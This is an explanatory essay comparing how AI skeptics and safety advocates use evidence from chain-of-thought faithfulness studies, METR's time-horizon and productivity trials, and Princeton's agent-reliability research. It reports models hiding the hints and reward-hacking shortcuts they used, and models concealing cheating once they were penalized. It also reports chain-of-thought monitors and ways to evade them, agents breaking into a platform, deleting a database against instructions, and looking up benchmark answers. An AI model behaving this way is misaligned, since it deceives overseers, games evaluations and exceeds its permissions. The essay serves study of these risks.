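Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint at one of the answers. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer. Another was a message saying that the model had gained unauthorized access to a system and giving it the answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the cause, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning text mentioned using it.

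When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average. For example, if a hint changed the answer on 40 questions out of 100, the reasoning would mention it on 10 of those 40. The rate for DeepSeek's R1 was 39%. The researchers corrected for answer changes that would have happened by chance. For hints that involved something improper, such as the unauthorized access, the rates were lower, at 20% for Claude and 29% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity did not cause the omissions.

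In a second experiment, the team trained models in six settings where a planted shortcut let a wrong answer earn the reward. The models learned to take the shortcut more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

### Two readings of the same text

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks people should stop calling the text a model writes before its answer "reasoning". In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that developers reward models for correct final answers, so nothing forces that text to mean what it appears to mean. The words may help simply because they put the model in a better position to produce the next ones.

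In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), his group trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example included a record of the steps a standard search algorithm had taken, and a checker could tell whether a record was valid. Models trained on correct records often produced a correct path even after producing an invalid record. The group then trained models on mazes paired with records from different mazes, which made the records useless as explanations. These models found paths about as well as those trained on correct records, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

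A month or two later, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and about 40 others, from most of the leading AI companies and several safety organizations, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They call readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety and ask developers to preserve it. They accept that the text is often incomplete, but argue that a model has to use it as working memory when a task is hard enough, so a model planning something complicated and harmful would probably have to write some of it down. OpenAI researchers had already seen models write that they would cheat on a programming task. An automated monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of such cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions. When the researchers penalized the model for writing about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

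Kambhampati and Korbak's group need the same kind of experiment, in which researchers change something and see whether a model's written reasoning and its answer change together. Researchers can plant a cause for the answer and check whether it appears in the reasoning, as Anthropic did. They can also alter the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, or remove it to see how much ability the model loses. It would be strong evidence against Kambhampati's view if altering only the meaning of the reasoning reliably changed the answer to match, and against the view of Korbak's group if models could do difficult and dangerous things while writing nothing relevant.

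Both positions are largely compatible with the 2025 results. Small maze-solving models may tell us little about models trained on most of the internet, and using a hint is easy enough that a model can do it without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested harder tasks in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), and found that models struggled to evade monitoring when they had to write out their reasoning to complete the task.

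A text can also omit much of a model's reasoning and still be useful to a monitor. If a harmful project takes ten steps and the text has a 25% chance of revealing the plan at each step, a monitor that reads everything has a 94% chance of catching it. At 2% per step, the chance is only 18%. These figures assume that the steps are independent, but a model that has learned to omit something will probably omit it every time. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) focuses on this distinction between how faithful a text is and how useful it is to a monitor.

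### Less text, more ability

OpenAI researchers reported in December 2025 that training had not yet done much harm to monitorability. The news since then has been worse for Korbak's group. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects the companies' disclosures. OpenAI found "a substantial decrease" in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and said the model could do many more tasks without a chain of thought. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

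Kambhampati was right that people should not mistake a model's written reasoning for its computation. But models now solve harder problems with less writing, so more of the work must be happening in their activations. This counts against reading his argument to mean that models don't really work problems out. It also makes the interpretability research described earlier more urgent to safety advocates, because reading the activations may soon be the only way to check how a model reached its answer.

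Smaller studies show that measured faithfulness depends on the details of the test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports such variation, so no single percentage describes a model's faithfulness. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) deals with models whose reasoning text and final answer differ. This difference matters most to a person disputing a decision, who may see only the answer.

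The two sides would also respond differently to the same result. If the wording of the text turns out not to matter, Kambhampati doesn't object to developers replacing it with something unreadable that works better. Korbak's group would want them to keep it readable even if the model performs somewhat worse. Losing readable reasoning could have serious consequences. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught them if it had been running.

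For now, outside skeptics and safety advocates can seldom run the experiment on the best models. Companies have reasons to withhold the raw reasoning text, since competitors could train on it. Davies and Bearman want qualified third parties to have access to it, along with details of how each model works. They also propose that developers regularly report five indicators, including faithfulness. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each reported some but not all of them.

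## METR's measurements and their two audiences

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that specializes in giving AI models tasks and seeing whether they succeed. Anyone can run such tests on a public model, whereas AI companies decide who may read their models' raw reasoning. Beth Barnes, a former alignment researcher at OpenAI, founded METR, and its staff study whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. In March 2025, METR reported that the length of the software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. In July 2025, it reported that AI tools had made experienced programmers slower. Safety advocates mostly repeated the March result, and skeptics mostly repeated the July one.

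METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the money would pay for methods of testing whether AI systems can act as autonomous agents, and for helping companies and governments run the tests. Other donors include grant-makers focused on catastrophic risk, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, along with the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences. METR refuses money from AI companies and from employees of the leading ones, though the companies let it use their models for free. It lists no skeptics' group as a donor. Skeptics get the results without paying for them, so the two camps have never had to divide METR's budget.

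METR times programmers because it worries that AI will speed up AI research, perhaps until new models arrive faster than anyone can check them. METR told Marcus in an email that it partly wanted to know how close AI was to automating the job of a research engineer at an AI company. It ran an experiment instead of asking the companies' employees, which people often proposed.

### Sixteen programmers, with and without AI

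*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial with 16 programmers who maintain large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on theirs for about five years. Each programmer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the programmer could use AI for each task.

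On jobs where the coin flip came up for AI, the programmers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other jobs, they had to work without generative AI. They recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour. Because the coin was flipped for each job rather than each programmer, METR could compare each programmer's work with and without AI.

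The programmers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with it, and after the study they believed they had needed 80. The measured time was equivalent to 119 minutes. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with 34 economists predicting 61 minutes on average and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 62.

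The raw gap was bigger, at 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder by the programmers' own forecasts, and METR corrected for this.

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to find out where the time went. With AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's work, and doing nothing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The team considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the programmers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down.

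The programmer Simon Willison suspected that a learning curve explained the result. More than half of the participants had never used Cursor, and the one person with over 50 hours of experience with it worked faster with AI. Nate Rush, who helped lead the study, replied that earlier studies had found speed-ups among people with no more experience than this. Rush also pointed out that heavy users of AI may have become worse at programming without it, so testing only them could make AI look more useful than it is. The trial can't settle whether more experience would help, because it included only one experienced Cursor user.

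### The caveats that went missing

In August 2025, METR (2025) warned that readers might wrongly conclude from the result that AI tools were not useful in general, even though METR had just published evidence that AI could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. The trial paper also cautions that AI may well help on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might speed up even these programmers.

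Marcus (2025), in *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, called the study "shocking." He wrote that the finding would be a serious blow to generative AI's main use if it was general and could be replicated. Although the result suited his views, he used the study fairly, quoting METR's caveats at length, including that the result did not show a fundamental limit on what models can do.

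Other accounts were less careful. *What Actually Happens When Programmers Use AI Is Hilarious*, a Futurism article by Al-Sibai, said that experienced programmers are "better off without AI assistance." That omits the setting (projects they already knew thoroughly) and the date (early 2025). The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* reported that some developers had AI tools and others did not. In fact, each developer worked both with and without AI. This is the best feature of the design, because in a comparison between two groups of eight people, the slower group might just be worse programmers. *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they're faster*, a post on a Bucknell University blog, expressed a wish for the paper to reach the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Microsoft, as an answer to hype about cutting jobs.

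One of the 16 programmers wrote a thread about taking part. In the LessWrong discussion *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a reader objected that the programmer seemed to be looking for reasons to dismiss the study. The reply was that the results were fine and the problem was how people would interpret them.

### From success rates to a length of time

METR's other measurement is meant to put a 2019 language model and a 2026 agent on the same scale. An ordinary benchmark can't do this, because old models score near zero on hard tests and new models score near 100% on easy ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) instead uses the time a task takes a person as the scale. Most of its 170 tasks take between three seconds (picking out a shell script from four file names) and eight hours (speeding up a trading program), and a few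 take longer.

METR first times skilled people on a task. Suppose three of them finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes. METR takes the geometric mean, the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, which is 60 minutes. (The ordinary average, 70, gives more weight to the slowest person.) It ignores the times of people who failed. Then an AI model attempts all the tasks. An invented model might produce these results:

| Human time | Model succeeds on |
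| --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 8 tasks out of 10 |
| 1 hour | 5 tasks out of 10 |
| 4 hours | 2 tasks out of 10 |

METR then fits a curve for the probability *p* that the model completes a task that takes people time *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

*β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 1/2 whatever *β* is, so *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which METR calls the model's time horizon. In the example, *h* = 60 minutes and *β* = 1 fit the table exactly, so the model's time horizon is one hour, although the model may need only a few minutes to do a task that takes a human an hour.

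By this measure, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

David Rein, a METR researcher, explained why METR uses software tasks in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. The dangers that most concern METR depend on programming, hacking and AI research, and a computer can score such tasks automatically. AI companies also concentrate on these skills. Rein accepted that the results may therefore overstate what AI can do in other areas.

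### How safety advocates used the trend

Kwa and colleagues extended the straight line on their logarithmic graph to estimate that AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031, or as early as 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued. The group behind *AI 2027* called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and treated this as a sign that AGI might be about three years away.

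The trend could also restrain expectations. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought horizons might jump to eight hours by August 2025, but they had not. Horizons doubled about every 135 days that year, which was faster than before but slower than a sudden breakthrough would have produced. Greenblatt has since joined METR's staff.

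By February 2026, general news outlets were covering the graph. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the whole technology world as closely following the graph's latest update.

### Three objections, and METR's answers

Marcus and Ernest Davis, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, rejected the graph in 2025, though they thought METR had built the tasks with "exemplary care" and had written a mostly responsible paper. They objected mainly that human time is a poor measure of difficulty for a machine. People take longer to count the words in a longer passage, but the task is no more complicated. They thought one could assemble a set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another set that takes 20 minutes on average, and that GPT-4 would get half of each set right. The horizon would then depend on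 which tasks the tester chose.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin added that the tasks are too tidy. When METR scored them for "messiness" (such as whether the situation changes or a mistake has serious consequences), no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin also objected to how METR measured the time humans take. METR had about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people recruited through its staff's contacts, and it paid participants by the hour, which rewards working slowly. It also paid bonuses for speed, but most participants could not expect to win one.

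METR concedes much of this. In January, METR (2026) published a list of the measure's limitations, written by one of the paper's main authors. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. One model's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20. METR defends the measure by arguing that the trend matters more than any single number, and that models were improving about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones.

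Later checks mostly support this defence. In a LessWrong reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error in those times could make a model's horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. So Witkin was largely right about individual horizons but probably wrong about the trend. However, stronger programmers may have done the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for that.

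Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a more specific flaw. For AI, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult than one that takes 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases on the graph. This makes progress up to 30 minutes look more impressive than it was. It does not explain the growth since then, because Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily above 30 minutes.

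Another complaint was about the 50% threshold, since few employers would keep an assistant who fails half the time. Kwa and colleagues had also calculated 80% horizons, which were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate. For the invented model above, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. METR accepts that some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or better. The same curve would put the invented model's 98% horizon at 73 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, far more than it has. Some skeptics have built separate measures of agents' reliability instead.

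The third objection was to extrapolating the trend. *How to game the METR plot* noted that progress in 2025 had fallen between horizons of one and four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks, and criticized the safety community for changing its forecasts and research plans on that basis. METR replaced flawed tasks and added longer ones in early 2026. It had also grown wary of long extrapolations. In its January list, METR pointed out that the *AI 2027* group's forecasting model could put the arrival of an automated programmer anywhere from 2028 to 2050, depending on one number about which there was little data.

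### Why both results can be true

METR's measurements suggested that in mid-2025, AI could complete tasks that take a programmer an hour about half the time, but that it also made programmers slower. Epoch AI, a research group, raised a similar puzzle when it asked why people still write their own emails if AI can do tasks that take an hour.

A large part of the answer is that METR's task lengths are based on the times of people who were skilled but new to the code. On a small set of jobs from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI's success rate was consistent with the contractors' times. The tasks in the trial took maintainers about two hours on average. If the same ratio held there, they would have taken a contractor 10 to 36 hours. On the curve above, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete between 3% and 9%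 of such tasks, so programmers who gave them to the AI would usually have to repair the result.

This explanation is rough because METR had only a few such jobs to compare. The standard of success also differed. Automatic tests decided whether the AI passed METR's benchmark, while a project's maintainers also wanted documentation, tests of their own, and code in the house style. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often get the core of these jobs right but omit those additional requirements. In *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, a talk to software engineers, Becker (2025) reconciles the two results by examining what counts as success in each measurement.

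METR's *Why donate?* page presents both studies to possible donors as achievements, despite the contrast between them. Its summary of the trial mentions that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them, the finding most relevant to AI companies' reports of their own progress.

People from both camps reviewed the trial. Becker and colleagues thank Davis, who with Marcus had criticized the time horizon graph, and Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*.

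### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, it reported that it could not trust the results, because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI (METR, 2026). Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One programmer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Another compared the old way of working to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

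This hides some of AI's benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand. AI saves 10 minutes on each of six tasks and 50 minutes on each of the other four, cutting the total from 1,000 minutes to 740, a saving of 26%. If the programmer keeps the four tasks with the largest savings out of the study, METR measures a saving of 10%.

The ten returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. METR nevertheless judged it likely, based on what participants said, that AI sped programmers up more than it had in early 2025. It described its data as very weak evidence for the size of the change. The first trial had shown, however, that programmers are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Giving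 up paid work rather than working without AI is better evidence than an opinion about it. It shows that programmers value the tool, though they may value it for making work pleasant as well as fast.

People who had relied on the first result accepted the update only in part. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, correctly told readers that METR had not found an 18% boost. Bowley accepted that AI was probably making coding faster, but objected that less code was reaching users and that systems were becoming less stable. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, updated in October 2026, still gives the most prominence to the 2025 trial. It accurately notes that METR's later estimates could not reliably establish current gains, but leaves out METR's judgment that a speed-up was likely. A failed measurement also cannot support the title's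 claim that productivity hasn't moved.

Both writers argue that faster coding need not mean faster delivery, because reviewing and testing also take time. This is reasonable, but the 2025 trial measured how long tasks take to finish, and on that question the evidence had moved against the writers.

### The November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were rapidly improving at the skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the updated graph includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment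 than at coding.

METR had also added tasks that a computer can't easily score. In one test that Newsroom America describes, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. The poor results match what he and Narayanan had argued all along, though METR found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

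*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), published the next day, calls METR's staff competent and honest but argues that extrapolations from their graph are badly misleading. Naam compared those extrapolations with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in the companies' own research. At 80% success, the horizon extrapolated from METR's data was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same model, and 41 times Google's.

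Part of such a gap could come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection that Naam discusses. Suppose 15% of the jobs in a company's records were impossible. To succeed on 80% of all jobs, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. On the curve above, that would cut its 80% horizon by a factor of about four, which would still leave most of a 33-fold gap unexplained. The comparison is strong evidence that horizons from tidy tasks don't apply directly to messy work, but much weaker evidence about whether the growth is real.

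Skeptics and safety advocates therefore both rely on METR's data, and often on its reputation for honesty, but still disagree about AI. This pattern is fairly consistent among the handful of writers discussed here. Skeptics want to know whether AI helps people do their actual jobs, while safety advocates want to know how soon it will automate AI research, so each camp can accept every number METR publishes and still consider the other's favourite number irrelevant. An evaluator is more likely to change minds if both sides say beforehand which result would persuade them. Participants in a forecasting exercise that used tests like METR's did this, but almost nobody who cited the 19% or the doubling time had.

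METR has since tried to answer its original question directly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff saw confidential evidence inside the company. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports the main estimate and that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) took the report as a sign that "we are running out of time" before AI improves itself without human help, but acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong.

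Anthropic had used its right to redact the report to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz, who expects disaster, regretted the redactions. Naam, who thinks the forecasts are far too fast, called the redactions irresponsible and asked Anthropic to publish the kind of data that OpenAI has published.

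## Critics of benchmarks, paid by safety funders

METR studies how AI might become dangerous, and skeptics use its results without paying for them. By contrast, funders worried about AI's dangers help pay for a group at Princeton University whose leaders, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue that benchmark scores overstate what AI agents can do in practice. Kapoor writes in *Developing rigorous AI evaluation for trustworthy science and policy* that "benchmarks reward shortcuts over genuine capabilities." The website, *SAgE*, lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and three Princeton programmes among the group's funders. OpenAI and Google let the group use their models for free.

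### What the funders say they are buying

In late 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents built from language models, and it eventually gave $25 million. Some experts expected such agents to outperform professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others thought that narrow tests and anecdotes made the models look far more capable than they were. Open Philanthropy wrote that researchers on all sides increasingly agreed that existing benchmarks could not settle the question. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, worried and skeptical experts had made the same forecasts for two popular tests but still disagreed about the danger from AI.

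Open Philanthropy wanted tests that could change the minds of both skeptics and worried experts. A high score should make a skeptic much more open to the idea that agents might soon automate large parts of important professions or cause a catastrophe, while a low score should make a worried expert less worried for the time being. Its call for proposals asked for construct validity, tasks with serious consequences, and scores that would rise gradually enough to give warning.

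Open Philanthropy's call also excluded tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests, measurements of alignment, and randomized trials of AI's effects on real work. The last exclusion left out evidence of how people actually use AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the most important kind.

Under this call, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $863,143 to Princeton for work led by Narayanan on a benchmark of AI research and development abilities, the abilities that safety advocates most want to watch. The grant announcement does not mention reliability, so it does not show that this money paid for the group's later reliability paper, which thanks Coefficient Giving only as one of several funders.

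Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects on testing language models so that they are less likely to "cause harm, make errors or be misused." It named Narayanan, whom it identified by his book *AI Snake Oil*, alongside Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists warning about catastrophic risks. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* calls for tests with construct validity and predictive validity (whether a result predicts what happens later), and says many current tests are easy to "train to." It lists a project called "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents," after an engineering term for 99.999%. But the programme's research agenda begins with misalignment, so reliability is only part of what it funds.

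Open Philanthropy repeated its reasoning in a 2025 call, which offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million. In the discussion under Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, a reader objected that disagreements about AI risk were "performative." The funder's representative replied that many skeptics "really do sincerely hold their beliefs."

### Four kinds of reliability

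The group released *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues) in February 2026 and later published a revised version at a machine-learning conference. The paper starts from industries where failures kill people. US aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, whereas AI developers usually report the share of tasks an agent completes. The paper breaks reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in total.

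| Dimension | What the testers did |
| --- | --- |
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared the outcomes, the steps and the cost |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was and checked whether it had succeeded |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and grade the harm |

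The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster.

But their safety score has a similar weakness. The score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent that does something severe in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that does something minor in 4% of tasks. No violation can count for more than four minor ones, even one that deletes a company's records. The scale was clearly not made for catastrophes, although it helps that the group also reports the frequency and severity of violations separately.

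### Two agents that succeed 60% of the time

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Let *p* be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on one task. Then

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time.

Suppose an airline tests two agents on ten kinds of refund request, five times each. Agent A handles six kinds correctly every time and gets the other four wrong every time. Agent B handles each kind correctly three times out of five. Both succeed in 30 of 50 runs, or 60%, but Agent A's consistency is 1 and Agent B's is (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04.

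The airline can use agent A for the six kinds of request it handles and send the other four to staff. With agent B, the airline has to check every answer, and two customers with identical claims may get different answers. But agent B is better if answers are easy to check. It solved all ten kinds of request at least once, so a programmer with an automatic test could run it several times and keep an answer that passes.

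A high consistency score therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent is useful. An agent that fails every task every time scores 1, while one that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores only 0.64. With just five runs, chance also affects the score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs never split evenly. The published paper corrects a mistake that four outside readers found in the preprint's version of this calculation.

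### Did reliability rise with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku in early 2024 to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The airline test originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

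Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their costs varied widely. Most handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request.

The newest models broke fewer rules, though charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation. On average, their stated confidence also came closer to their actual success rate. Discrimination, a separate measure of how well a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models got worse.

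Part of the flat trend may come from the consistency formula, which rates a weak model that fails almost everything as very consistent and a better model that succeeds about half the time as inconsistent. This might help explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so. They attribute the finding to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Discrimination is firmer evidence, because an agent that guesses gets the same score at any level of accuracy.

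The group used one set of supporting software per benchmark and tested none of the leading models released since September 2026. The results show that accuracy and reliability can diverge, but are already a poor guide to the size of the gap today.

### A brake or a hazard

A skeptic sees unreliability as a reason to expect AI to spread slowly. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because a programmer reviews the code before using it. An agent that works unattended has no such reviewer. If it succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, it may be a good assistant but an unacceptable replacement for an employee, so a careful company would keep the employee.

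A safety advocate would point out that companies are not always careful. An AI assistant from Replit, a programming company, deleted a production database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after travelling, and the airline refused to pay it. A tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

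The Air Canada case supports both the view that unreliable AI systems are a hazard and the view that their unreliability slows adoption. The airline put an unreliable system in front of customers, and the damages give other airlines a reason to wait before doing the same. The main question is whether organizations hold back before serious harm or only after it. Liability works reasonably well when a mistake costs one customer the price of a ticket, but it would come too late after a catastrophe.

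Unreliability also protects people from some of what safety advocates fear. If an agent's harmful plan has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, the plan works about 8% of the time at 95% reliability per step, and about 95% of the time at 99.9%. Research that makes agents more dependable would prevent accidents like Replit's, but it would also make such plans more likely to succeed. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not want. They also warn that companies could use good reliability scores to justify releasing a system too early.

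### What happened once a benchmark was solved

The group's earlier project looked at what agents do during a test as well as at their scores. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times, with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They then used language models to search the records and found that some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task, and some had used the wrong credit card to book a flight. A skeptic would say that looking up the answers made the agents' scores too high, while a safety advocate would worry more that the agents cheated.

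The records also revealed mistakes that made agents look worse. One benchmark told agents not to guess, so Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even when it had found the right information. More surprisingly, increasing models' reasoning effort lowered their accuracy in most comparisons.

CORE-Bench, which the group introduced in 2024, tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. Nicholas Carlini submitted an agent that came close to a perfect score on the hardest version after he corrected some grading errors. Researchers usually replace a solved benchmark with a harder one, but Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues kept CORE-Bench and examined it in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026).

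They found serious problems with the benchmark's construct validity: 15 errors in its 45 tasks, and shortcuts in 20 of the tasks. In some cases, an agent could read the answer from a file already in the folder without running the code. Earlier agents had rarely got far enough to expose such flaws. Fixing the shortcuts did not lower the high scores, so the agents could do the work without them. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and the next four scored 97.4%. The leading agents did about equally well on 19 further tasks, mostly from fields the original had not covered, such as physics and engineering.

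A benchmark score measures a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. Reading the score as a measure of the model alone gives a wrong idea of what the model can do. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with OpenAI's own scaffold and 51.3% with one the group had built. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

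On this benchmark, the more accurate agents were also more consistent. That seems to contradict the reliability paper, but the sample was only five agents, and high accuracy mathematically guarantees some consistency. An agent that averages 97% has to score at least 0.88 for consistency, while one that averages 85% could score as low as 0.49. The agents still estimated their own performance poorly. They succeeded 93% of the time but reported 32% confidence on average, and none was better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

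Nadgir and colleagues then tested whether agents help people. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, with an AI agent in 25 sessions and without AI in another 25. Sessions without AI took about 2.1 times as long. The true difference was probably larger, because five sessions without AI hit the three-hour limit and no AI sessions did. In 19 of the 25 AI sessions, the agent did all the work after a person set it up.

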